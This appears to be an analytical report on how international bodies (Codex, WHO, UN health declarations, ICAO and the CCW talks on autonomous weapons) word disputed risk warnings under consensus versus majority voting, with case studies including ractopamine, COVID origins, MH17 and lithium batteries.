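The Commission's Working Principles for Risk Analysis, adopted in 2003, use wording that both sides could accept. They state that "precaution is an inherent element of risk analysis" and require experts and governments to consider uncertainty explicitly. They do not include a separate precautionary principle that would allow a government to restrict a food when the evidence is incomplete.

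Under the principles, the Commission should not write a standard when there is evidence of a risk to health but the data are insufficient. It should instead consider a related text, such as a code of practice, if the available evidence supports one. The Commission can therefore still warn about an uncertain hazard, but by advising on how to reduce it rather than by setting a limit.

The Commission can also adopt a limit now and plan to review it. In 2003 it set a maximum of 50 micrograms per kilogram for patulin, a mould toxin, in apple juice, together with a code of practice for reducing contamination. It agreed to consider a lower limit, possibly 25, after producers had followed the code for four years. A planned review makes a compromise easier to accept because the stricter side does not have to give up its case, though tightening the limit later still requires a new decision.

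### Labelling genetically modified food

Members could vote on a numerical limit in residue disputes, but in the dispute over labels for genetically modified food they had several incompatible ideas of what a label was for. The Codex committee on food labelling began work on guidance in the early 1990s. The EU and consumer groups wanted labels so that shoppers could choose. The United States and other exporters objected that labelling a food because of how farmers produced it would suggest a danger that the evidence did not support.

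The Commission found it easier to agree on how to assess the safety of genetically modified foods. In 2003 it adopted principles for analysing their risks and guidelines for assessing modified plants and microorganisms. At the same session it could not agree on labels for animal feed derived from biotechnology, and sent that part of a code on animal feeding back for more talks.

The work on food labels ended in 2011 with the *Compilation of Codex Texts Relevant to the Labelling of Foods Derived from Modern Biotechnology*. The compilation brings together passages that members had already adopted and acknowledges that countries take different approaches. It also states that it does not imply that such foods are necessarily different from others simply because of how they are produced.

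The compilation neither recommends nor rejects labels. Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups, welcomed it as support for countries that wanted to require labels but feared a trade challenge. The agreed language let members finish the work, but after about two decades there was still no common rule for what a label should tell shoppers.

Codex members agree on labelling more easily when they accept that the hazard exists. In July 2026 the Commission approved guidance on "may contain" warnings for people with food allergies, according to FAO's *Global food safety standards body Codex agrees on new guidance*. Nobody disputes that traces of peanut can harm someone with a peanut allergy, so negotiators could concentrate on when a warning is useful.

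### What the narrow votes gained and cost

The votes gave governments residue limits they could use. Food Safety News' *Codex votes 69-67 to advance ractopamine limits for beef and pork* explains that the vote made it easier for exporters to challenge bans at the WTO. Less than six weeks after the 2012 vote, Taiwan announced plans to allow ractopamine residues in imported beef, though it was also under American pressure to do so. During the zilpaterol debate, some developing countries that did not permit the drug still wanted a limit because it would help them check imported meat. In *Codex Alimentarius Breaks Deadlock on Veterinary Medicines* (2012), the industry group IFAH welcomed the end of the ractopamine deadlock.

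Opponents thought a bare majority gave a standard too little authority. The European Union argued in its *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) that standards "also need to be universally accepted" to apply everywhere. The Council of the European Union (2012) regretted that the majority was only two votes. China had made a related argument in 2011, saying that it and the EU together produced 70% of the world's pork. Even the United States, which had wanted the ractopamine limits, said that votes on standards should be a rare exception.

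The votes did not change the opponents' policies. The EU kept its ban on ractopamine, and in February 2013 Russia stopped importing American beef and pork because of the drug. The hormone limits of 1995 did not open the European market either. The United States and Canada challenged Europe's hormone ban at the WTO, and in 1998 the WTO's appeals body ruled that the ban did not rest on a proper risk assessment. The EU kept the ban and faced higher tariffs on its exports.

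Requiring consensus probably would not have won more acceptance for the same limits. The opponents already had bans and would not have agreed to the limits, so the likely alternative was no limit at all. A wider margin did not persuade the EU either, which remained firmly opposed to the zilpaterol limits after they passed with almost two thirds of the votes.

There is little sign that governments stopped cooperating with Codex, which was the larger risk. The European Community did not carry out the threat its observer made in 1995, and it joined the Commission as a member in 2003. At its 2023 session, the Commission adopted all standards other than the zilpaterol limits by consensus. These included more than 400 pesticide limits, some with EU reservations.

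## What has happened to contested warnings at the WHO and in UN health declarations?

Codex members can spend years trying to agree on a standard and vote if they fail. Disease outbreaks require faster decisions, so the International Health Regulations, a treaty on how countries report and respond to health threats, give one official, the WHO's Director-General, the power to declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after hearing from experts. The event must be extraordinary, put other countries at risk through international spread, and potentially require a coordinated international response.

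Before deciding, the Director-General convenes an Emergency Committee of experts. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, Director-General since 2017, explained the decision at a July 2022 press conference on mpox, a viral disease then called monkeypox. According to the transcript (WHO, 2022), he must weigh information from affected countries, the three criteria, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence, and the risks to health, of international spread and of interference with traffic.

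Neither governments nor the committee can veto a declaration. Governments of countries with cases still influence the result, because they brief the committee and supply most of the data.

### Divided committees in 2020 and 2022

The committee on the new coronavirus first met on 22 January 2020. WHO (2020) reported that the members "expressed divergent views" and that the committee advised against declaring an emergency. The Chinese authorities then announced new containment measures in Wuhan, and Tedros asked the committee to meet again the next day.

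At that second session China reported 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths. The committee accepted that people were infecting one another and that a quarter of the confirmed cases were severe. Several members still thought it too early to declare an emergency, given the "restrictive and binary nature" of the declaration. The committee could only recommend an emergency or no emergency, so it asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert.

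A week later, China had 7,711 confirmed cases, almost 14 times as many as on 23 January, and 170 deaths, according to WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2020). Another 18 countries had 83 cases in total, and the virus had spread from person to person in three of them. The committee agreed that the outbreak met the criteria for an emergency, and Tedros declared one.

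PAHO's *Final report by the first IHR (2005) Emergency Committee* (2022) records that on 23 June 2022 the mpox committee advised against declaring an emergency and Tedros concurred. The committee met again on 21 July but could not agree on any advice, and Tedros declared an emergency two days later. At the press conference, Mike Ryan, the WHO's emergencies chief, confirmed a reporter's understanding that this was the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's recommendation.

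| Meeting | Confirmed or reported cases | Committee | Director-General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–23 January 2020 | 557 in China | Divided; advised against | No emergency |
| 30 January 2020 | 7,711 in China, 83 elsewhere | Agreed in favour | Emergency |
| 23 June 2022 | 3,040 in 47 countries | 11 against, 3 in favour; advised against | No emergency |
| 21 July 2022 | 14,533 in 72 countries | 9 against, 6 in favour; no agreed advice | Emergency |

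The committee's division in January 2020 delayed the declaration by a week because the Director-General customarily follows the committee's advice. Tedros was free to overrule the committee on 23 January, but Ryan said in 2022 that the Director-General always tries to agree with it.

The delay affected the formal emergency label more than the content of the warning. On 23 January the committee had already told all countries to expect imported cases and to prepare to find, isolate and trace them. The WHO's records cannot show whether governments would have moved faster under a formal emergency.

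The 30 January statement also contains a lot of praise for China. The committee welcomed China's "commitment to transparency" and wanted the declaration to be seen "in the spirit of support and appreciation for China". A week earlier it had asked China for more information on how it was managing the outbreak. The praise softens the warning. Chinese officials briefed the committee that day, but it is not clear from the published statement whether they asked for the wording.

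#### Reasons for and against

In January 2020 the published case against a declaration was a single sentence. For mpox, WHO (2022) printed both sides' reasons at length.

Members in favour thought the outbreak plainly met all three criteria. Cases were rising in more and more countries, the true number was probably higher, and nobody fully understood how the virus was spreading. Members against replied that the WHO's risk assessment had not changed since June. Most cases were in 12 countries, with early signs of decline in some of them, and the disease seemed mild. Nearly all the patients were men who have sex with men, so health services could focus on one group.

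Other reasons concerned the effects of a declaration. Opponents feared that it would stigmatise gay men, especially in countries where homosexuality is a crime, and that it would "artificially increase the perception of the risk" and so create demand for scarce vaccines. Supporters expected it to release money and political attention, and thought governments should deal with stigma directly instead of treating it as a reason to stay quiet. Members could agree on the evidence and still disagree about the declaration, because they were partly arguing about how people would react to it.

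The two mpox meetings also show how loosely the WHO uses the word "consensus". Tedros said the committee had resolved the question "by consensus" in June, when its members split 11 to 3, but a 9 to 6 split in July counted as no consensus. He stressed that these were not votes. The chair goes round the table to sense where the discussion is heading instead of calling a vote, which would turn the committee's advice into a decision.

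The July meeting split nine to six against a declaration, so majority rule would have produced advice against one. Tedros described the Director-General's role as that of a "tie-breaker", although the committee was not evenly split. Leaving the decision to an official prevented a divided committee from blocking the warning, but a different Director-General could have issued no warning given the same evidence and the same split. Publishing the members' reasons at least lets readers judge the decision.

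The emergency label is still too crude to show differences in risk. When Tedros declared the mpox emergency, the WHO rated the risk as high in Europe but moderate everywhere else. In January 2020 the committee wanted an intermediate level created "in a way that does not require reopening negotiations" on the regulations, presumably to keep governments from bargaining over the text. Governments amended the regulations in 2024, but they added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", rather than an intermediate one.

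### How a laboratory origin became "extremely unlikely"

An official can decide quickly whether an outbreak is an emergency, but finding out where a virus came from takes access to a country's hospitals, markets and laboratories, which only that country's government can give. In May 2020 the World Health Assembly asked the WHO to identify the source of the new coronavirus, and the WHO negotiated the terms of a study with China.

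*How The WHO's Hunt For Covid's Origins Stumbled In China*, a Wall Street Journal investigation available from Kanebridge News, gives the most detailed account of those negotiations. Some governments wanted the Assembly's resolution to call for an immediate inquiry, but China objected, according to a former American official, and the adopted text gave no date. The terms of reference that the WHO and China agreed in July 2020 did not mention a laboratory accident or provide for full laboratory inspections. They also gave China a veto over who joined the team, the Journal found, although a WHO spokesman said China had not objected to anyone.

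The international team spent four weeks in Wuhan in early 2021, two of them in quarantine. On 8 February it met its Chinese counterparts to rate four ways the virus might have reached people. Members argued for and against each one, then voted by a show of hands for one of five phrases, which ranged from "extremely unlikely" to "very likely" and had no probabilities attached.

The joint WHO-China team rated infection through an intermediate animal as "likely to very likely", direct infection from the original animal host as "possible-to-likely", frozen food as "possible" and a laboratory incident as "extremely unlikely", according to the summary of its report in *WHO releases report on COVID-19 origin-tracing joint study with China* (2021) by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. Team members told the Journal that the laboratory rating was unanimous.

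#### The mission leader's two accounts

Peter Ben Embarek, the Danish food safety specialist who led the international team, first described the ratings as the product of argument among scientists. He said at the report's launch, in WHO's *Press briefing by the international team* (2021), that members had convinced one another, and that the report would have set out different views if they had failed. He said agreement made the report stronger than "two or three different sets of views" would have. He also conceded that the team had not audited any laboratory and that an accident was "not impossible".

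Another account came out that August in a documentary on the Danish channel TV2. According to the Washington Examiner's *WHO leader says Chinese pressure shaped conclusions on lab leak*, Ben Embarek told the programme that the Chinese side at first did not want the report to mention laboratories. He replied that nobody would find the report credible if it left them out. The two sides were still arguing 48 hours before the mission ended. His counterpart then agreed to mention the lab-leak hypothesis, "on the condition we didn't recommend any specific studies to further that hypothesis".

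Ben Embarek was less direct when asked whether China had required the phrase "extremely unlikely", answering that "it was the category we chose to put it in at the end, yes". He said he himself thought a laboratory leak was "unlikely", the next category up on the team's scale.

Ben Embarek later told the Washington Post that the English version was mistranslated, without saying which words were wrong. The WHO's spokesman first said the same but then told the Washington Examiner that the original Danish article had quoted Ben Embarek accurately. According to the South China Morning Post, the WHO said the interviews dated from March and April and contained nothing new. Other evidence supports the part of his account about further studies. Moritsugu (2021) reported in *COVID had animal origins* that a draft of the joint report proposed more research on every pathway except the laboratory one,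 and Ben Embarek had announced the same when he left Wuhan.

The team had little to base the rating on. During the visits to laboratories, members could ask questions but "did not have the opportunity to consult any documentation", as Ben Embarek put it in Medical Xpress' *Documentary probing COVID source puts China lab back under spotlight* (2021). Dominic Dwyer, an Australian microbiologist on the team, told the Journal that they had not seen the data on staff testing. The show of hands also took place in front of colleagues whose government had already ruled out an accident, so it is weak evidence of what each person privately believed. The rating was not necessarily wrong, however. Many scientists thought an animal origin much more probable, and several members of the team plainly agreed with the rating.

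The categories overlapped, which made the result less clear. A laboratory worker who caught the virus from a bat while collecting samples would fit both the laboratory pathway, rated "extremely unlikely", and the direct pathway, rated "possible-to-likely". The joint report did not mention such a case, but Ben Embarek told TV2 that he put it in the "probable" group.

In Codex disputes, governments that disliked a reassuring statement could block it. Here the reassurance helped the host government, which had a say over the text and controlled the data. The governments that doubted it had no say over the text. Fourteen of them, including the United States, complained after publication that the team had "lacked access to complete, original data and samples".

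Tedros disagreed with the rating before the report came out. On 11 February 2021, two days after the team announced its ratings, he told member states that all hypotheses remained open. On 15 February he told the team by video that its position was unsubstantiated, according to a WHO spokesman quoted in *WHO leader and Wuhan Institute of Virology collaborator clashed in ‘ugly’ meeting*, an article by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that has criticised the mission. Peter Daszak, a member of the team whose organisation had funded work at the Wuhan institute, wrote in an email that Tedros had tried to get them to change the rating. The WHO denies this. The rating stayed in the report, and Tedros kept contradicting it in public.

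### What the advisory group found in 2025

In November 2021 Tedros set up a standing group of 27 scientists to advise the WHO on the origins of new diseases. Its members serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of governments. The group met 52 times before publishing its final report on the coronavirus, WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), on 27 June 2025.

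| Possible route | Joint team, 2021 | Advisory group, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| From an animal, directly or through another species | "Possible-to-likely" if direct, "likely to very likely" through another species | Best supported by the available science |
| Frozen food from abroad | "Possible" | No new evidence for it since 2022 |
| Laboratory accident, including infection during field research | "Extremely unlikely" | Impossible to rule out or prove without more information |
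| Deliberate manipulation, then a leak | Not among the four routes | No evidence favouring it over natural mutation |

The group withdrew a reassurance that nobody had been able to check. It had found no new evidence of a laboratory accident. China had not provided the health records of laboratory staff or the documents on safety procedures that the WHO had requested. According to WHO (2025), China had also withheld hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients and details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets. The missing information also limited the case for an animal origin. The group had sent requests to Germany and the United States too, and wrote that it had not received everything it needed.

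At least four of the scientists who presented the 2021 report also signed the 2025 one: Thea Fischer, John Watson, Hung Nguyen-Viet and Elmoubasher Farag. They had gone from saying "extremely unlikely" to saying they did not know, after more than three years in a group that did not need any government to approve its text.

The condition that Ben Embarek described, that the 2021 report recommend no laboratory studies, may have mattered more than the rating. The report did recommend testing blood donated in Wuhan before 2020 for antibodies. Chinese scientists later tested 43,850 samples and found no antibodies, which suggests that the virus was not spreading widely before December 2019. No comparable study of the laboratories followed. A recommendation alone might not have produced one, because the advisory group asked for laboratory information in 2022 and China did not supply it.

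#### How the group handled dissent

The group's preliminary report in 2022 recommended looking further into the possibility of a laboratory accident. Three members, from China, Russia and Brazil, disagreed, and Health Policy Watch reported that a footnote named them and recorded their objection. They argued that no new scientific evidence called the 2021 conclusion into question. They were thus using a phrase that had come out of bargaining as a reason not to check it, much as negotiators cite agreed language to avoid reopening it.

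By 2025 the disagreement had hardened. Yungui Yang of China, Vladimir Dedkov of Russia and Sowath Ly of Cambodia asked the group not to list them as authors. Carlos Morel of Brazil made the same request and resigned two weeks before publication. A footnote names them without giving their reasons, so readers cannot tell which sentences they rejected.

Marietjie Venter, chair of the WHO expert group on COVID-19's origin, said openly that the group had not reached a consensus, according to ASCP's *WHO Expert Group Unable To Determine Consensus Answer On COVID-19's Origin* (2025). Global News quoted Tedros as saying that some disagreement was "to be expected". The remaining 23 members published the text and later restated its findings in a *Nature* comment, excerpted in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*.

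The WHO did not need the four dissenters to sign, so they could leave and the remaining 23 people could state the finding as strongly as they thought the evidence supported. If the report had required everyone's agreement, the sentence on laboratories would have been the most likely to be cut.

### Two UN health declarations

Governments draft the UN General Assembly's health declarations, so the texts combine findings about risk with the governments' own commitments. Two recent declarations became much weaker between the zero draft and the final text, mainly in their commitments.

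The first UN declaration, from September 2024, covers antimicrobial resistance, which develops when bacteria and other microbes evolve to survive the drugs that used to kill them. Heavy use of those drugs in farm animals contributes to it. The second, from 2025, covers mental health and non-communicable diseases such as heart disease, cancer and diabetes.

| Subject | Zero draft | Final text | What changed |
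|---|---|---|---|
| Antimicrobials in farming | A cut of at least 30% by 2030 | "Strive to meaningfully reduce" their use by 2030 | Commitment: the number went |
| Taxes on tobacco and alcohol | Raise them to the levels the WHO recommends | Consider introducing or raising them, according to national circumstances | Commitment: the benchmark went and "consider" came in |
| Taxes on sugary drinks | Raise them to the levels the WHO recommends | No mention | Commitment: deleted |

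The findings survived much better. The 2024 declaration still describes resistance as one of the most urgent threats to global health, and it links bacterial resistance to 4.95 million deaths in 2019. Governments also kept a target of reducing those deaths by 10% by 2030. The 2025 declaration still names tobacco, alcohol and unhealthy diets among the main causes of disease.

That pattern is close to what the theory predicts, except that some of the numbers stayed in. The deaths and farming targets were both precise, but the farming target was more vulnerable because identifiable livestock producers and the companies that sell them drugs would have had to pay for a 30% cut, while every country can hope for fewer deaths.

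The findings in both warnings changed little. Dropping the commitments still removed some information, because a farm ministry can infer roughly how large a change the drafters thought the hazard called for from a 30% target, but not from the word "meaningfully". But a government can decline to tax sugary drinks without denying that they cause harm, so counting the deletion of that tax as a weakened risk statement would exaggerate the effect of consensus on the science.

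#### The vote on the 2025 declaration

Governments adopted the 2024 declaration by consensus. They expected to do the same with the text on non-communicable diseases at a high-level meeting in September 2025, and the tax wording was one of the concessions made to reach agreement. At the meeting, the American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., rejected the declaration, saying it went beyond the UN's proper role. Because there was no longer a consensus, the text went to the General Assembly for a decision.

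In December 2025 the Assembly adopted the declaration by 175 votes to 2, with the United States and Argentina against and 1 abstention. Supporters of taxes on sugary drinks had given them up to reach a consensus. The consensus failed, but governments did not restore the taxes to the text before the vote.

The lopsided vote does not prove that the zero draft would have passed. Some of the 175 governments in favour may have supported the declaration only because it no longer contained the stronger tax language, and no government had to say publicly how it would have voted on the zero draft.

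## How has ICAO warned about dangers its member states dispute?

A warning about dangerous airspace usually concerns one country, whose government often knows most about the danger and has the most to lose from publicity. Disputes about these warnings are therefore partly about how much say that government should have.

### Why airspace warnings touch sovereignty

ICAO's Assembly of 193 states elects a Council of 36 to run the organisation between sessions. The Air Navigation Commission, a group of technical experts, advises the Council on safety. Below the Commission, panels of specialists from governments and industry work out the details. The Council and the Assembly can both vote but usually prefer not to.

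ICAO writes safety standards but does not control airspace. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, each state has complete sovereignty over the air above its territory. ICAO (2015) reminded its members that each state is also responsible for assessing the risks that conflict poses to civil aircraft there. In a statement that October, reposted by the aviation news site 50 Sky Shades, ICAO said it had no authority to override states by closing their airspace or rerouting traffic.

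A government at war has several reasons not to warn airlines about the danger. Closing its airspace costs it the fees airlines pay to fly over, and may amount to admitting that it doesn't control its own territory. A warning from another government can do the same damage, and may look like taking sides in the conflict.

### The conflict-zone repository

On 17 July 2014 a surface-to-air missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Ukraine had closed the airspace there below 32,000 feet three days earlier, but the plane was flying at 33,000 feet, where the airspace was still open.

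An ICAO task force proposed a single public website for warnings about conflict zones. A conference of member states backed the idea in February 2015, and the Council approved an interim procedure the next month. The Conflict Zone Information Repository went online on 2 April for an "initial evaluation phase", according to *Strategic Objective*, part of ICAO's annual report.

According to UN News' *UN agency unveils new online tool to reduce risks to aircraft*, only authorised state officials could submit a warning to ICAO's online repository, which would identify the submitting state. Any state mentioned in the warning could "review and approve the related information prior to public posting".

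That gave one state, the one with the most to lose, a say over each warning. In the simple model of vetoes, a state picked at random would on average accept a warning of half strength, but a government may accept almost nothing when the warning is about its own airspace. Asking one state instead of 193 therefore helps little if that state would have been the most reluctant anyway.

The Council reviewed the repository in June 2016 and decided to look for other ways to spread the information, according to *Actions Taken to Prevent the Risks to Civil Aviation* (2016), an ICAO Assembly paper submitted by European states, Australia and Malaysia. According to Bolt Flight's *Conflict Zone Information Repository*, an unofficial commercial web page, participation had fallen noticeably by January 2017 and ICAO closed the site that December. By the same account, the repository drew on notices that were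 already public, and many users preferred private services that shared information in real time.

The approval rule may have discouraged states from submitting warnings, but neither account gives it as a reason for the closure. The website mostly collected notices that had already been published, so it would have struggled against faster competitors under any approval rule.

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, can publish bulletins on conflict zones without the consent of the state in conflict. EU members first assess the risk together, taking airlines' views into account, and approve the text. The governments that must agree are those whose airlines and passengers are at risk, so their main interest is an accurate warning, although they may also have diplomatic reasons for restraint.

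#### What changed after MH17

The Dutch Safety Board, which investigated the crash, made eleven recommendations in October 2015. It asked ICAO to require states with a conflict on their territory to publish specific information about the threats early. It also asked ICAO to question states whose notices seemed inadequate, and asked member states to define more strictly when a state should close its airspace. The Netherlands pressed the matter in a working paper for ICAO's Legal Committee.

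In its 2019 follow-up, the Dutch Safety Board found that airlines and states had become better at assessing risks and sharing information about them, but that states in conflict still rarely closed their airspace. In January 2020 an Iranian surface-to-air missile brought down Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier but had kept its airspace open.

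The Dutch government then asked the Dutch Safety Board to look again, and the Board produced *Safe flight routes*. The report addressed its advice to the states that airlines come from, since the states in conflict had not changed. According to NL Times' *Law preventing flights over conflict zones needed* (2021), the Board wanted a law that would let the Dutch cabinet forbid flights over dangerous areas, as Germany, Canada and the United Kingdom already could.

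ICAO's current guidance, Doc 10084, is a manual on assessing the risk to flights over or near conflict zones. It describes how states and airlines should gather information and judge threats such as missiles. Because the manual gives a method for deciding when to warn rather than a list of dangerous places, no government has to accept a statement about itself.

### Naming the source of satellite interference

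Aircraft rely on satellite navigation systems such as GPS, whose signals are weak by the time they reach the ground. Jamming drowns out these signals with radio noise, while spoofing replaces them with false ones, which can make an aircraft's instruments show the wrong position. Military forces often jam and spoof signals to disrupt drones and missiles, which also affects civil flights nearby.

In March 2025 ICAO and the UN agencies for telecommunications and shipping issued a joint statement expressing grave concern about growing interference with satellite navigation signals. They asked states to protect the signals, keep enough traditional navigation equipment as a backup, and report incidents. The statement named no country, so every government could agree with it, including those doing the jamming. This fits the prediction that general statements of hazard survive consensus most easily.

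That autumn the ICAO Assembly condemned Russia and North Korea by name over recurring interference from their territory, which it treated as a breach of the Chicago Convention. According to the theory, blame is the first thing to disappear under consensus, but the Assembly can decide by majority, so neither state could block the text alone. Russia was also short of support, having just failed to win election to the Council.

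A condemnation puts pressure on a government, but pilots still need hazard notices that identify which routes have interference this week. The joint statement's request for reporting may therefore matter more to pilots than the Assembly's naming of the states responsible.

### Lithium batteries on passenger aircraft

Governments and companies disagreed over whether passenger planes should carry bulk shipments of lithium-ion batteries, the rechargeable kind used in phones and laptops. The dispute did not concern any one country's territory.

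A damaged or overheated lithium battery cell can go into thermal runaway, a chain reaction in which it heats itself, releases its stored energy and sets off nearby cells. *Enhanced Safety Provisions for Lithium Batteries Transported by Aircraft* (2019), a rule from PHMSA, the US agency that regulates hazardous cargo, reviews tests by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In those tests, halon, the gas that aircraft use against cargo fires, put out the flames but did not cool the cells, so thermal runaway kept spreading and the cells kept releasing flammable gas.

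If that gas ignites, the pressure can push open panels in the cargo compartment and let the halon escape. In the tests, the gas from about six fully charged cells, or 20 half-charged ones, was enough to raise the pressure by 1.2 pounds per square inch, while cargo compartments are designed to withstand about 1 pound per square inch.

The FAA's view of the danger had changed. Its 2006 tests found halon effective against lithium-ion battery fires, but larger tests later showed that it was not always enough. In ICAO's *Prohibiting the Transport of Lithium Ion Batteries on Passenger Aircraft* (2015), the aircraft manufacturers' association reported that three to ten cells could damage the lining of a cargo compartment. The association supported a ban until there was a safer way to ship batteries.

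#### How a ban became a condition

ICAO's Flight Operations Panel discussed the transport of lithium batteries in October 2015, a few days before the Dangerous Goods Panel was due to vote on a ban. ICAO's *Flight Operations Panel (FLTOPSP) Position on Transport of Lithium Batteries* (2015) includes both the proposed statement and the revised version the panel adopted.

Under the proposed wording, the panel would have agreed that dense packages of lithium-ion batteries were "not to be transported as cargo on passenger aircraft" until safer methods existed. After arguing at length over how strong the wording should be, members reached consensus on a different text, which said that commercial aircraft should carry lithium batteries "only if acceptable criteria can be identified" for managing the risk. It listed seven criteria, including the airline's abilities and the type of packaging.

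For cargo planes, the proposal had required only suitable packaging and shipping rules. The adopted text applied the same condition to all lithium batteries on every commercial flight, replacing the proposed ban for passenger planes. An airline that thought it could meet the criteria had no reason to stop carrying the batteries. According to the record, a number of members wanted an outright ban despite the consensus. Their names and number are not given, but the next panel knew that some experts thought the agreed sentence was too weak.

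#### The panel's refusal

The Dangerous Goods Panel rejected the ban at its meeting that month. Officials told the Associated Press that the vote was 11 to 7, according to Claims Journal's *UN Panel Rejects Rechargable Battery Ban on Air Shipments Despite Fire Risk* (2015). In The National's version of the story, *UN aviation panel rejects ban on air shipments of fire-prone batteries*, Germany's vote against was unconfirmed, which leaves ten confirmed opponents.

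The United States, Russia, Brazil, China and Spain voted for the ban, as did the pilots' and aircraft manufacturers' organisations. The votes against came from the Netherlands, Canada, France, Germany, Australia, Italy, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom, and from IATA, the airlines' trade group. Of the three main countries that make these batteries, China voted for the ban and Japan and South Korea voted against it, so commercial interest alone does not explain how governments voted.

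*Battery Ban Recommended* (Jackman, 2016) quotes the panel's report on why the majority opposed a ban. They believed that other measures would make the risk acceptable without a ban's "detrimental effect to worldwide demand and commerce". They also feared that a ban would lead shippers to send batteries without declaring them, which would be more dangerous, and thought each airline should assess its own risk. The report acknowledged that some airlines might not be able to do this without guidance.

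The panel instead recommended that airlines carry lithium-ion batteries at no more than 30% charge, with limits on the number of small packages. FAA researchers had found that thermal runaway did not spread at 30% charge in most of the cells they tested. The battery industry had asked for 55%, arguing that a low charge could harm the cells in storage. The Council's president, Olumuyiwa Benard Aliu, called the 30% limit "prudent enough" in a statement by ICAO (2015).

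#### The Council's ban

Less than four months later the Council banned the shipments. The table follows the question through ICAO.

| Body | Date | Position on lithium-ion cargo in passenger aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Flight Operations Panel | October 2015 | Carry only if acceptable safety criteria exist |
| Dangerous Goods Panel | October 2015 | Carry at up to 30% charge |
| Air Navigation Commission | January 2016 | Ban until controls make the risk acceptable |
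| Council | February 2016 | Ban from 1 April 2016, on an interim basis |

The Airworthiness Panel, which deals with the safety of the aircraft itself, also took a stronger position than the Dangerous Goods Panel. PHMSA quotes its finding that carrying lithium-ion batteries on passenger aircraft presented "an unacceptable risk to aircraft" under the conditions at the time. The Commission agreed, though Claims Journal (2016) reported that the Commission wanted to lift the ban if new packaging proved safe enough. An association of battery makers called the decision an "unprecedented departure" from ICAO's procedures because it overrode the Dangerous Goods Panel's experts.

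The Commission and the Council relied largely on test results that the Dangerous Goods Panel had already seen, but each group usually asked a different question. The Dangerous Goods Panel worked on the safety of individual packages, and ICAO's rules did not limit how many packages a shipper could send. The Airworthiness Panel asked whether the aircraft could survive a fire. Because several expert groups covered overlapping subjects, one group's refusal did not settle the matter.

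The case also shows that consensus is not to blame for every weak text. The Dangerous Goods Panel could vote, and a majority opposed the ban. The decision changed because a higher body could reconsider it, not because a majority overcame a veto.

The ban did not cover cargo flights. ICAO's *Report of the Dangerous Goods Panel Working Group on Energy Storage Devices* (2025) summarizes three major accidents, all on cargo flights, that investigators had linked to lithium batteries with varying certainty. PHMSA counts four deaths and three destroyed aircraft in these accidents. Passenger planes carry far more people, which is a good reason to protect them first, but the pilots' unions still wanted protection for cargo crews.

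The Council described the ban as temporary, and ICAO (2016) expected the new packaging standard by 2018. The working group's report gave a date of January 2027. The delay kept the ban in place, just as delay keeps a Codex limit in place once it is adopted. If the Council had waited for the standard before acting, the same delay would have kept the batteries on passenger planes.

### Publishing a finding with the objections to it

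Accident reports can be even more sensitive than cargo rules, because a finding may damage an airline, a manufacturer or a government. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which governs accident investigations, does not require the states involved to agree on the report.

The state in charge of the investigation sends a draft report to the other states taking part, such as those that registered, operated, designed or built the aircraft. They have 60 days to send significant comments, with evidence. The investigators must then either amend the report to reflect a comment or, if the commenting state wishes, append the comment to the final report. A state can therefore have its objection published with the report, but it cannot force the investigators to remove a finding.

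The MH17 report shows how an international investigation can publish a finding that a participating state disputes. Investigators from Ukraine, Russia, Malaysia, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States cooperated with the Dutch Safety Board, but the Board alone was responsible for the text. It concluded that a warhead from a Buk missile system had destroyed the plane. Russia disputed the Board's identification of the warhead and missile. The Board kept its conclusion and included an appendix with the comments it had rejected and its reasons. Readers can compare the two positions, which they could not have done if the states had negotiated one vague sentence about "a high-energy object".

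The rule is easier to accept because these reports do not assign blame. When the MH17 report came out, ICAO quoted its Council president as saying that such investigations aim to improve safety, not to apportion "liability or blame". The Board identified the weapon but not who had fired it. The ICAO Council considered responsibility in a separate case brought by Australia and the Netherlands, and found in May 2025 that Russia had failed to meet its obligations under international air law.

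Appended comments are useful only if the investigating state publishes them properly. In December 2022 Ethiopia released its final report on the 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX. The US National Transportation Safety Board complained that Ethiopia had linked to an outdated version of the board's comments instead of appending them in full. The board, which thought the report paid too little attention to the crew's performance, then published the comments itself.

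## Do states write stronger text on autonomous weapons when they can vote?

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a human operator intervening. They offer a closer test of decision rules than airspace or batteries do, because largely the same governments discuss them under two different rules. The 128 parties to the CCW decide by consensus in Geneva, while the 193 members of the UN General Assembly can vote in New York. The comparison is imperfect because the Assembly passes short political resolutions, while CCW parties have been drafting rules that could become a treaty.

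### The expert group's report

In 2023 the CCW parties gave their Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) new instructions to "consider and formulate", by consensus, the elements of an instrument (UN, 2025). The parties deliberately left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. The experts speak for their governments, unlike the scientists who write IPCC reports.

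The group worked from a draft that its Dutch chair kept revising. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as international humanitarian law, the law of war, requires. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". But it contains hardly any risk statements. Biased data, "automation bias" (trusting a machine too readily) and "unintended engagements" appear only as problems for states to prevent, with no explanation of how likely or severe the harm might be.

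In July 2026 the chair circulated a draft report based on this text. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes what the draft contained and what had been removed.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons with effects the user cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Use prohibited |
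| Permitted targets | "Restrict their use to military objects" | No such restriction |
| Predictability and reliability | Not mentioned | Required, along with traceability and explainability |
| Weapons that target people | No specific ban | No specific ban |

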